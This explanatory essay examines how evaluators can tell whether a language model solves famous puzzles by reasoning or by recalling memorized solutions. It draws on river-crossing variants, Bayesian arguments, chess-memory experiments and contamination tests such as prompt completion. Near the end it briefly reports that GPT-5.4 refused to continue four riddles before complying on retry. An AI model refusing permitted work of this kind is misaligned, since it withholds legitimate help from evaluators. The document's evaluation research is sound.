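# Telling memorized solutions from real problem solving in famous-puzzle evaluations

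## What a correct answer to a famous puzzle leaves open

Famous-puzzle evaluations test language models on riddles, logic puzzles and games that people have published and discussed for years. Evaluators like them because the answers are easy to check and people usually have to think to find them. But the solutions are as easy to find as the puzzles, so a model that answers correctly may have worked the solution out, reproduced one from its training text, or done some of both. The finished answer can look the same in each case.

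In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued that correct output is only a first step toward understanding intelligent behavior, because it reveals little about the process that produced it. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) applies that argument to riddles, whose solutions circulate online along with the reasoning behind them.

### How puzzles and their solutions reach a model

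A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Developers train the model by running text through a neural network and adjusting the strengths of the network's connections whenever a prediction is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of this text comes from the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that most models' training data is built partly on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages, and that a typical training set contains between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens.

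A well-known puzzle appears many times in such a collection, because encyclopedias, teaching sites, forums and blogs all print it, usually with the solution underneath. Developers remove duplicates, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this process in unusual detail. After a first round of filtering, the developers had 38.7 billion web documents. They found that 67% of these were exact duplicates and kept 12.8 billion, then removed near-copies and long repeated passages. But these steps catch only matching text, so when two sites tell the same puzzle in their own words, both versions can remain. The developers then repeated the pages they rated highest, up to seven times each, and those pages may well have included a clear explanation of a classic puzzle.

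*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. *Memorization* is producing a solution because it, or a near copy, was in the training data, without working it out from the case at hand. Contamination makes memorization possible but not certain, since a model may retain nothing usable from a page that appeared only once in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, and that it can inflate scores until they reflect memorized answers more than ability.

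Many models can now run in a *reasoning mode*, writing out their working at length in a *reasoning trace* before they answer. The same report illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a reasoning mode answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Such a trace doesn't prove that the model solved the problem, because training data now contain worked reasoning as well as answers. In a later training stage for Olmo 3, about 8 billion of 100 billion tokens were synthetic examples of step-by-step thinking, many of them traces written by other models. Fascendini and colleagues point out that a model may therefore have memorized only what reasoning looks like, and that it is getting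 harder to tell such a model from one that really reasons.

A model can also work as an *agent*, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next, as when it plays a text adventure. It can then rely on memory by replaying a *walkthrough*, a published step-by-step solution to the game. Because a full game takes many moves, a model that wins may have mixed remembered moves with improvised ones.

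### One river crossing in several versions

The wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle is one of the most famous logic puzzles. The oldest known version appears in a ninth-century manuscript that scholars attribute to Alcuin of York, and folklorists have recorded others from Scotland to Zimbabwe. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a set of test problems from Meta, places it among the reasoning problems that appear most often in training data.

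A farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one item. If the farmer leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. The trick is to bring something back. The farmer takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, returns with the goat, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and finally takes the goat over again. That makes seven crossings. (Taking the cabbage before the wolf works equally well.)

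An evaluator can alter this puzzle in ways that put different kinds of pressure on a remembered solution:

| Version | Example | Fewest crossings | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the famous, widely published version | Farmer, wolf, goat and cabbage | 7 | Whether the model can produce the solution by any route at all |
| Retold variant: new names, setting or notation, same logic | A guard moves three prisoners between floors in an elevator that holds the guard and one prisoner; Bruno fights with Ana and with Carl whenever the guard is away | 7 | Whether success depends on the familiar wording |
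| Answer-changing variant: looks like the original but has a different correct answer | The farmer has only a goat | 1 | Whether the model answers the question as written or repeats the famous solution |
| Rule variant: a rule itself changes | The boat holds the farmer and two items | 3 | Whether the model can work under rules that the famous solution does not assume |

The categories overlap, since changing a rule often changes the answer too. The wording of the question also matters, because if the boat holds two items instead of one, the old seven-crossing plan still gets everything across safely. An evaluator therefore has to ask for the fewest crossings to detect a model that merely repeats the old plan.

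The goat-only version is a *trivialized variant*, an answer-changing variant whose edit makes the puzzle easy. Mind Matters' *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!* (2024) relates how the engineer Abhijit Mahabal asked ChatGPT how a man and a goat could cross a river with a boat. The reply had the man cross back and forth and finally carry over a cabbage, although the question contained no cabbage. This is an *intrusion*, an error in which the model applies the original puzzle's answer or reasoning to a variant it does not fit. Intrusions are more informative than ordinary mistakes because they point to the source of the wrong answer. Similarly, The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* described models that proposed five crossings for a farmer with two chickens, although the boat had room for all three. These are anecdotes about models from 2024,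 and they cannot establish how often models fail.

Variants that retell the puzzle or change its rules have to be new as well as different from the famous version. Versions with a fox, a goose and some corn have circulated for generations, and a model may have memorized those too. Some African versions already use the larger boat, which can carry two items, but they forbid the traveler to leave any two items together.

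Patel and colleagues avoid this trouble by changing several things at once. Their traveler weighs 60 kg and has a raft that carries at most 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage and an added dove weigh 1 kg each, and the dove provides 5 kg of lift while the traveler holds it. The full load comes to 77 kg, too much for one trip. But the traveler can cross with the wolf, the cabbage and the dove at 67 kg, and with the goat at exactly 70 kg, so three crossings are enough. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.796 out of 1 at their highest reasoning settings. The grading awards partial credit, including for ruling out one and two crossings, so this average is not the share of correct answers.

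An evaluator who needs many new puzzles can use *generated instances*. A program produces puzzles under the usual rules, for example with five items and a random list of conflicting pairs, and a solver computes the answers.

### Why the original carries so little information

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes the weakness of the original precise. Suppose that an evaluator is weighing two explanations of a model's performance, recall and reasoning, and starts at even odds. All the success rates below are illustrative and come from no experiment. After a correct answer, the probability of reasoning is

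P(reasoning | success) = P(reasoning) × P(success | reasoning) ÷ [P(reasoning) × P(success | reasoning) + P(recall) × P(success | recall)]

If an evaluator starts with a 0.5 probability that a model is reasoning rather than recalling, and each method would solve the original puzzle 95% of the time, a correct answer leaves that probability at 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.475) = 0.5. On a variant that recall would solve 10% of the time and reasoning 90% of the time, a correct answer raises the probability of reasoning to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, while a wrong answer lowers it to 0.1.

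A correct answer multiplies the odds that the model reasoned by the ratio of reasoning's success rate to recall's, which is 1 for the original and 9 for the variant. With a ratio of 1, asking the original repeatedly gains nothing. If a famous puzzle is also hard, a correct answer can be evidence against reasoning. For example, if recall would solve it 95% of the time and reasoning only 60%, a correct answer lowers the probability of reasoning from 0.5 to about 0.39.

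A variant is less informative if its solution has leaked onto the web. If recall would now solve it 60% of the time, a correct answer raises the probability of reasoning only to 0.6. A variant is also less informative if the edit makes the puzzle harder than intended. If reasoning would solve it only half the time and recall still 10% of the time, a wrong answer lowers the probability of reasoning to about 0.36 instead of 0.1. Using more variants helps. Under the original assumptions, correct answers on two variants raise the probability to about 0.99, provided that the variants differ enough for the results to be independent.

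Models have scored much higher on original puzzles than on edited versions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on 25 classic puzzles, while the best model tested, OpenAI's o3, solved 59.7% of the edited versions.

### From recall to derivation

The calculation treats recall and reasoning as entirely separate. This simplifies the arithmetic, but a model can reach an answer through any mix of the two.

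Verbatim recall is at one end of the range. The wording of the question matches a text from training, and the model reproduces the seven steps that followed it. Handling new names, such as a goose in place of the goat, requires only slightly more than recall. Template matching requires some real inference from the new text. In the puzzle about the guard and the prisoners, the model has to identify a problem with three items, one of which conflicts with both of the others, and work out that Bruno occupies the goat's place. It can then reuse the schedule of trips from the original puzzle.

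At the far end of the range, the model derives the answer from the rules and doesn't need a memorized sequence of crossings. The farmer and the three items can each be on either bank, which gives 16 arrangements. Six are unsafe because they leave the wolf with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage, while the farmer is on the other side. A solver can move between the ten safe arrangements, taking the farmer and at most one item across each time, until everything is on the far bank. The shortest such path has seven crossings. The same procedure still works if the size of the boat or the list of conflicts changes.

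Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, call the strategy in the middle of this range *pattern-based reasoning*: the model recognizes a problem as an instance of a familiar type and applies that type's solution. They argue that memorization is the limiting case, in which the model has already seen the same instance. On this view, reciting the original and solving the elevator version differ in degree, by how far a problem can depart from the stored one before the model no longer recognizes it. They abandon the older choice between memorizing and reasoning because it has become too coarse for newer models, most of which did well when familiar puzzles about what other people know were moved to unfamiliar settings.

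It is harder to say where pattern-based reasoning ends and full reasoning begins. Models also learn to search through safe arrangements in training, and a skeptic could call that search a very general template. Gabay and colleagues say that a model reasoning in the full sense derives its answer from the particulars of the instance, whereas a pattern-based one needs only to find the known structure that the instance fits. Even if the boundary stays vague, an evaluator can use this distinction by changing a detail that matters under the rules but that the familiar template leaves out, and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

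Relying on patterns is not a fault in itself. Experiments on memory for chess positions show that strong players do it. Fascendini and colleagues consider the defense that looking for a trick in any question that resembles a riddle is statistically sensible, because most such questions online contain one. They reply that a model doing this still has not checked whether the particular question it was given contains a trick.

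How a model reaches the answer doesn't matter to someone who only wants the solution to a classic puzzle, and recall is probably the most reliable way to supply it. Evaluators usually want to predict how the model will do on unpublished problems. Suppose that two models both score 95% on famous puzzles, one by recall and the other by derivation, and that they solve unfamiliar ones at the illustrative rates of 10% and 90%, respectively. Their scores on new problems would then differ by 80 percentage points despite their equal scores on famous ones. A model that matches templates would fall somewhere in between, and its score would carry over only to the extent that a new problem resembles a type it has already met.

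## How chess players recall real and scrambled positions

Psychologists studying chess faced a similar problem decades before language models existed. Strong players can play several games at once without seeing the boards, or write down twenty games from an exhibition the night before. These feats could come from exceptional memory, unusually deep calculation or familiarity with the kinds of positions that occur in chess. To separate these explanations, researchers compared how well players of different strengths recalled positions from real games and positions with randomly placed pieces.

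### What masters see in a few seconds

Adriaan de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978) describes experiments that began in 1938. Players, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, thought aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position from a real game. On one position, de Groot compared five grandmasters with five experts, who rank below masters. The grandmasters looked only slightly further ahead, with their deepest lines averaging 6.8 steps to the experts' 6.6. But four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, and none of the experts did. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters knew from experience which lines to examine, so they spent their calculation on moves that mattered.

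If that was right, the difference should appear within seconds, before anyone had time to calculate. De Groot tested this in 1944 with positions from little-known master games. The four players were Euwe, de Groot himself (by his own description a weak master), an expert who had been champion of Utrecht, and a weaker club player. They looked at each position for a few seconds (15 in one case), took about half a minute to organize what they remembered, and then reconstructed the position. They earned a point for each correctly placed piece, lost points for errors, and received small bonuses for details such as the balance of material. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the available points, the expert 68% and the club player 51%, although the two weaker players sometimes had slightly longer to look.

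The players' comments suggest that the masters mostly recognized typical formations, such as a king hemmed in by its own pieces, and took in each formation as a unit. Memories of particular games were fairly rare in these sessions. One position with 22 pieces vaguely reminded Euwe of a game between Reuben Fine and Salo Flohr, and made de Groot think of a famous game that Paul Morphy played in an opera box. It came from neither game, yet Euwe reproduced it perfectly after five seconds, and de Groot's only mistake was an extra pawn. In the terms used for puzzles, recognizing formations is closer to pattern-based reasoning than to exact memorization.

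De Groot also criticized a Russian experiment, published in 1927, for comparing masters with people who did not play chess at all. The masters scored three times as high, but de Groot pointed out that any reasonably experienced player would have done the same, so the result did not show anything specific to masters.

### Scrambling the pieces

De Groot's results left open the possibility that masters simply have better memories. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested this by comparing recall of real and scrambled positions. Their participants were a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur), and a beginner. The real positions came from books and magazines, and the middle-game ones had 24 to 26 pieces. Chase and Simon made the scrambled positions by taking real ones and moving the pieces to random squares. Players saw each position for five seconds, then rebuilt it on an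 empty board with no time limit.

The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt on real middle-game positions, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. The master lost this lead on scrambled positions. Fernand Gobet and Simon later estimated from the published graph that the master placed 2.0 pieces correctly, the Class A player 2.5 and the beginner 3.0. A master with a better memory for objects on a grid should have kept the lead, so Chase and Simon inferred that the master's advantage depended on structure that scrambling had destroyed.

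The master recalled 16 pieces, fewer than the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's strongest players typically managed. Chase and Simon suspected that the positions they had used explained the gap, because some came from weaker players' games and several came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. They repeated the test with nine positions from a book of puzzles taken from master games. The master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the Class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. So even among real positions, recall depended on how closely a position resembled those the players knew.

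In this second test, the master recognized the source of four of the nine positions, each within a second, but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%). Having seen the exact position before added almost nothing to the master's general familiarity with positions of that kind. The result is only suggestive, since it comes from one player and nine positions, but it illustrates how a person can do very well on familiar material without having stored the particular item. An evaluator who found no copy of a puzzle in a model's training data could not rule out a similar effect.

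### Chunks and templates

Chase and Simon explained the master's performance by *chunks*, groups of pieces that a player has seen together so often that they function as a single unit in memory. Short-term memory holds only a handful of units, whatever the person's skill, so a beginner who uses one unit for each piece soon runs out. A master who can fit four or five pieces into each of five units can recall 20 or more pieces.

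Chase and Simon timed how quickly players placed pieces to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. In a separate task, players copied a position that stayed in view, glancing back at it as often as they needed. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds and tended to be related: they defended each other, stood on neighboring squares or had the same color. Pieces placed on either side of a glance were related little more often than chance would predict. Pieces separated by pauses of more than two seconds in the recall task showed the same pattern, so Chase and Simon used those pauses to mark the boundaries between chunks.

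By this measure, the first chunk the master recalled from a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three types: chains of pawns, the usual defensive arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one color. The master also recalled more chunks, about 7.7 per position against 5.3 for the beginner, although the theory predicted roughly equal numbers. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organize chunks into larger structures, or might fill in some pieces from general knowledge of where they usually stand.

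Simon and a colleague estimated, by extrapolating from a computer model, that a chess master knows 10,000 to 100,000 chunks, according to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), a review of four theories of chess memory. That is comparable to the number of words a competent speaker of English knows, and Chase and Simon thought that learning that many chunks would take at least ten years.

Later experiments exposed weaknesses in this account. *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, by Gobet and Simon, notes that masters can recall several boards shown one after another, and that an interrupting task barely affects their recall. Neither should be possible if they hold everything they remember in a small short-term store. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed the *template theory*, in which a chunk that a player meets often enough grows into a template with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. A template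 typically covers about ten pieces. A template for a common type of middle game might fix the position of most of the pawns and leave a slot for the square of a particular knight. In the computer model of the theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds but filling a slot takes only a quarter of a second, so an expert can store a good deal of new information during a five-second glance.

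Template matching on the puzzle about the guard and the three prisoners would need similar structures, but the chess experiments provide no evidence that language models contain them.

Familiar patterns may not explain the whole effect. In *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, Lane and Chang set out an alternative in which stronger players also have better conceptual knowledge, which helps them remember positions. For example, a player who sees that White is attacking on the king's side can work out where several pieces probably stand. Scrambling destroys both the plans and the patterns, so a large drop in recall on scrambled boards fits both explanations.

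### The small advantage that survives scrambling

The finding that masters lose their whole recall advantage on random positions rested on thin evidence, though psychology textbooks repeated it for more than two decades. Each of Chase and Simon's three players recalled only two scrambled middle-game boards, so a difference of about one piece could easily have gone unnoticed.

In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group outscored the weakest in 12 of them, with Chase and Simon's study the exception. If skill made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, the strongest group would come out ahead in at least 12 of the 13 with a probability of about 0.0017. Most of the individual experiments had found no statistically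 significant difference because both the effect and the groups were small.

On scrambled positions, players recalled about one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo rating, which is based on a player's results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% against them. On real positions, the same rating difference corresponded to about five extra pieces. Scrambling therefore removed roughly four fifths of the stronger players' advantage, so Chase and Simon's main conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form.

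Chunks can explain the remaining fifth, because small familiar patterns sometimes turn up on a random board by accident. Some arithmetic shows how often. Suppose that a program drops six white and six black pawns at random onto the 64 squares. The six rows on which pawns can legally stand contain 42 pairs of neighboring squares and 36 runs of three. The expected number of same-colored pawns standing side by side, counted in pairs, is

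2 × 42 × (6 × 5) ÷ (64 × 63) ≈ 0.63

and the expected number of rows of three is

2 × 36 × (6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (64 × 63 × 62) ≈ 0.035

On average, a familiar pair appears about five times in eight random boards, and a row of three about once in 29. Larger formations are rarer. A player who knows thousands of small patterns will spot more of these chance patterns than a beginner, but they add only a piece or two to what the player recalls. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulations, the program recalled more pieces from random boards as it learned more chunks from real games, although with diminishing returns.

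They also considered other explanations. Strong players did not seem to be guessing more, since they placed no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. But masters also know the board itself better, which could help them recall any arrangement of pieces. For example, they can tell more reliably whether e4 is a black or white square.

Two other psychologists, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang, argued that these boards were not fully random. Shuffling the pieces of a real position changes where they stand but not which pieces there are, so the board still has one king of each color and a plausible number of pawns, which a master could exploit. Vicente and Wang predicted that masters' advantage would disappear if the pieces were also drawn at random.

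In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters ran this experiment in 2003 with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. Each player saw 25 positions for five seconds each. Some were real, some were shuffled in the usual way, and some were "truly random", with both the pieces and their squares chosen at random, so a board might contain three black knights. The table gives the average percentage of pieces recalled.

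| Group | Real positions | Shuffled pieces | Random pieces on random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 83.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| Masters and experts | 61.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Moderate to strong club players | 55.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Weak club players | 40.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

The correlation between rating and recall was 0.68 on real positions, 0.36 on shuffled ones and 0.34 on truly random ones. The last figure was statistically significant, contrary to Vicente and Wang's prediction. After Gobet and Waters controlled for age and general visual memory, the rating difference between an average club player and a grandmaster corresponded to recalling about 1.25 more pieces on a truly random board. The stronger players reported trying no harder than the others, and they were no better with the computer mouse. However, the effect is slight, and the grandmasters' raw average was below that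 of the masters and experts.

The experiment also included boards on which only one third or two thirds of the pieces were random. With one third random, grandmasters' recall fell from 83.7% to 28.1%, far below the 53.0% predicted by the computer model of template theory. Skill still made more difference on these boards than on more scrambled ones. Gobet and Waters suggest that players changed their approach when the boards looked strange. Some reported giving up on the whole position and memorizing a single row or corner.

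Mirroring a real chess position preserves which pieces attack and defend which, but moves them to squares where players rarely see them. Gobet and Simon (1996) tested recall of mirrored positions in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*. Even masters recalled them less well, which suggests that players store a pattern together with its usual place on the board. Mirroring is the nearest chess equivalent of a retold puzzle variant, since it changes the surface but keeps the logic.

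Experts in other fields also have a small advantage in recalling scrambled material. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies of music, computer programming, sport, board and card games and other fields. Experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples (903 participants) for which they could calculate an effect size, the average correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41. Studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished, and a statistical correction for this lowers the estimate to about 0.29.

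The correlation was highest in music, at 0.69, and Sala and Gobet think the scrambling there was probably milder. Some of the musical tests used five notes with only nine possible positions each, so a random sequence would often resemble a real tune. Scrambling meant something different in programming, where experimenters shuffled the lines of a program but kept each line intact. The correlation there was 0.36.

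Gobet co-wrote the review, the 2003 experiment and the meta-analysis, and also helped develop the template theory they support. But the meta-analysis draws on many other researchers' data, and the direction of the effect is consistent enough to make it hard to defend the old claim that stronger players have no advantage at all in recalling scrambled positions.

### Recalling a position and finding a move

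In all these experiments, players reproduced positions they had seen. Recall is easy to score, but playing chess requires finding good moves, and a person can be good at one without being good at the other.

In 1982, Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds showed semi-random positions to 24 players of different strengths for eight seconds, had them reconstruct the boards, and also had them choose moves. Stronger players recalled the positions no better than weaker ones but chose better moves, so some of their skill carried over to positions where they had no measurable advantage in recall. A study of this size could easily have missed a recall advantage of one piece, but so small an advantage is less likely to explain the better moves.

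Holding took the result as evidence that skill depends more on searching ahead and evaluating positions than on recognizing patterns. In their reply, *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon argued that familiar patterns suggest which moves to consider, since a player cannot examine every legal one. On their view, a player may rely on patterns at every step of a search, even in a position that nobody has seen before. So showing that a model can solve new problems does not show that it does so without stored patterns.

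Familiar patterns can also mislead. Psychologists call one form of this the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, a person has jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and must measure out 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several puzzles that could be solved the same way, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The same method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 is much simpler. Most people who had practiced the longer method used it and missed the shortcut, which people without the practice usually found.

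Luchins also included a puzzle on which the recipe fails. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target is 25. The recipe yields 42, but 28 − 3 gives the answer. Many people who had practiced the recipe could not solve this puzzle. The two kinds of test correspond to the river crossing with the larger boat and the one with only a goat.

In work published in 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet found the effect among chess experts. They used a position that players could win in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a knight checkmates a king trapped behind its own pieces. The other was shorter but less familiar. When asked for the shortest win, many experts found the smothered mate and never saw the shorter solution. In a second version, a small change to the board made the smothered mate impossible but left the shorter win intact. Experts found the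 shorter win much more readily in this version, so they had been capable of finding it in the first.

When the familiar solution was present, the experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected, so more knowledge does not always make players more rigid. Bilalić and colleagues also recorded eye movements. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares relevant to the solution they already had. Their reports were sincere but inaccurate, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a model's reasoning trace as a record of how it reached its answer.

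Scrambled-board experiments measure how much performance falls when familiar structure is removed. Studying Einstellung requires a different experiment. Bilalić and colleagues kept the familiar structure and measured how much it interfered, by comparing two nearly identical positions, only one of which allowed the familiar solution. Researchers do something similar when they edit riddles to look for intrusions in language models.

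### Using the design on language models

The most useful feature of the chess experiments is that they vary both the player and the material. In Gobet and Waters's data, grandmasters' recall fell from 83.7% on real positions to 18.3% on shuffled ones, a loss of 65.4 percentage points, while weak club players lost 27.8 points. The difference between the two losses, 37.6 points, is a better guide to what the grandmasters' additional experience contributed than the grandmasters' loss alone. It is still imperfect, since weak club players know some patterns too, and scores close to zero leave little room for differences between groups.

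An evaluator can likewise give the original puzzles and their variants to several models and to people who have never seen the originals. If everyone's score falls by the same amount, the variants are probably just harder. If one model's score starts near the others' but falls much further, that model probably relied more on familiar material. De Groot's complaint about the Russian study applies here too, because a comparison group that cannot handle the basic rules is useless as a baseline.

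It also helps to alter a puzzle in steps, changing the names, then the notation and then a rule, and to note where the score drops. A single heavily altered version would show only that the model fails somewhere. The early chess studies used one kind of scrambling on very few boards, and their conclusion that experts kept no advantage turned out to be wrong. A model that scores somewhat higher than a weaker one on altered puzzles could likewise be relying on fragments of the original that survived the edit, so the score alone doesn't prove that it reasoned from the rules.

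The analogy is limited mainly because "recall" means something different in each case. The chess players recalled a board they had seen seconds earlier, and the experiments measured how their knowledge helped them take it in. With a language model, the worry is that it stored the solution itself during training, perhaps long before the test. A model can usually consult the whole puzzle while it answers, so it doesn't need to fit 25 pieces into a few units of short-term memory. Copying a scrambled board perfectly would not show whether the model can play chess, so when researchers give language models scrambled boards, the quality of the moves is more informative than the accuracy of the copy.

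A memory test can use any arrangement of pieces, even one with three black knights and no king, but a scrambled puzzle that someone has to solve may have no solution, or several. The evaluator must check for this before counting an answer as wrong.

The chess researchers knew a good deal about their participants' experience. Ratings placed the players on a common scale, and de Groot could choose obscure games that they were unlikely to have studied. A model has no equivalent rating for how often a given puzzle appeared in its training data, so an evaluator needs evidence to label a puzzle either familiar or unfamiliar.

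## Checking whether a model has already met the solution

Before altering a puzzle, an evaluator can look for signs that it was in the model's training data. The most direct check is searching that data, but this is possible only for models with open training data, such as Olmo 3, and a search for matching words misses retellings. For most models, the evaluator has to infer exposure from the model's output, publication dates or the probabilities the model assigns to the text.

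### Completing a problem from its opening

In a completion test, the evaluator gives a model the first part of an item and compares the model's continuation with the real text. A model that has never seen the item can write a sensible continuation but should rarely use the same words.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the test to check whether Qwen2.5, a family of open models, had memorized popular math benchmarks. They suspected it had because other researchers had raised its scores on those benchmarks through reinforcement learning even when the rewards, which normally go to correct answers, were random or went to wrong ones. The same training did little for Meta's Llama 3.1.

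One test cuts each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and lets the model continue, always taking the most probable next token. One problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 math problems, is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

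The strictest score is exact match, the share of problems that the model completes word for word. A second score, ROUGE-L, gives credit for partial overlap. In the form that Fascendini and colleagues used for riddles, it is

ROUGE-L = 2 × L ÷ (words in the real text + words in the model's continuation)

where L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose that the real text continues "must cross a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage" and the model writes "must cross a river with a fox, a goose and some corn". Each has 12 words, and eight match in order, so the score is 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.67.

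The table gives the percentage of problems that two of the models in Wu and colleagues' study completed exactly. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 | 55.4 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
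| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

No single score separates recall from a lucky guess on every kind of item, because some endings are much easier to predict than others. With 80% of the text visible, both models guessed the exact endings of some problems in the two newest sets, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, probably because competition problems often end in stock phrases. With 60% visible, neither model completed any of the 130 problems in these sets, so luck cannot plausibly account for the 273 MATH-500 problems that Qwen completed at that cutoff.

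The AIME result is less certain because it rests on six completions among the 30 problems from 2024 and none among the 30 from 2025. If all 60 problems were equally easy to complete, the probability of all six falling in the 2024 set would be about 0.012.

ROUGE-L needs a baseline too. On the new problems with 60% visible, both models averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 without reproducing a single ending. Fascendini and colleagues counted a riddle as nearly verbatim only at 0.8 or above. They showed the models 40% of each riddle, after a pilot in which 20% was often too little to identify it. At 60%, the hidden text was largely a closing question such as "How is that possible?", which a model can guess from knowing how riddles end. River-crossing puzzles are similarly predictable, since nearly all of them end by asking how to get everyone across. An evaluator should therefore try the test on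 new puzzles of the same type first, then choose how much of each puzzle to show and a ROUGE-L threshold that the new puzzles almost never reach.

### From a remembered question to a remembered answer

A model that can complete a question has not necessarily memorized its answer. Wu and colleagues also counted how often a model reached the correct answer after seeing only part of the problem. With 60% of each MATH-500 problem visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AIME 2024, Qwen scored four out of 30 whether it saw 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem. Getting the same score with more than half of the text hidden is hard to explain unless the model already knew the problems.

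The model may still have worked out the answers. With 40% of the text visible, it restored 39.2% of the MATH-500 questions exactly and answered 41.2% correctly. The two figures would be similar if it usually recalled the question and then solved it. The continuations contained coherent working, and some included computer code that nobody had run, so Wu and colleagues suspected that the training data included benchmark problems with full solutions. The test does not show whether the model repeated such solutions or used its own skill to solve questions it remembered.

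Their next experiment tested whether Qwen was simply good at mathematics. They used a program to generate new arithmetic problems and repeated the reinforcement learning on them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, but random rewards brought no reliable gain. If mathematical strength explained the earlier improvement, random rewards should have helped here too. The comparison is imperfect because long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new.

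### Why a failed completion proves little

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further to act as an assistant, which can hide what it has memorized. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the pre-trained version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the problems exactly, while the assistant version completed 7.4%. Yet both versions solved 74.0% of the problems when given the full text. The assistant version may still have the problems memorized but be less likely to continue text, or it may rely less on what it memorized. An evaluator who tested only the assistant version would have missed signs of exposure for at least four fifths of the problems that the pre-trained version completed.

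The prompt's format also affects the result. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 40% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. The model answered 41.2% of the problems correctly when it received plain text, but only 10.0% when the same text was in its official chat format. Evaluators often have only chat access to commercial models, so they may see the lower figure.

GPT-5.4 refused to continue four of Fascendini and colleagues' 30 riddles, though it complied each time on the first retry. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many of the riddles but reproduced only one nearly word for word.

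Paraphrase is a particular problem with famous puzzles. A benchmark problem usually has one official wording, but the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle appears in countless versions, and a model could learn the seven crossings from them without storing any one text. A model that fails to complete a puzzle's text may therefore still have seen the solution. Completing the text does show exposure, but it doesn't show that the model recalled the answer. Similarly, the chess master in Chase and Simon's second test recognized four positions from published games but reconstructed them hardly better than the rest.

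### Direct questions and unprompted knowledge

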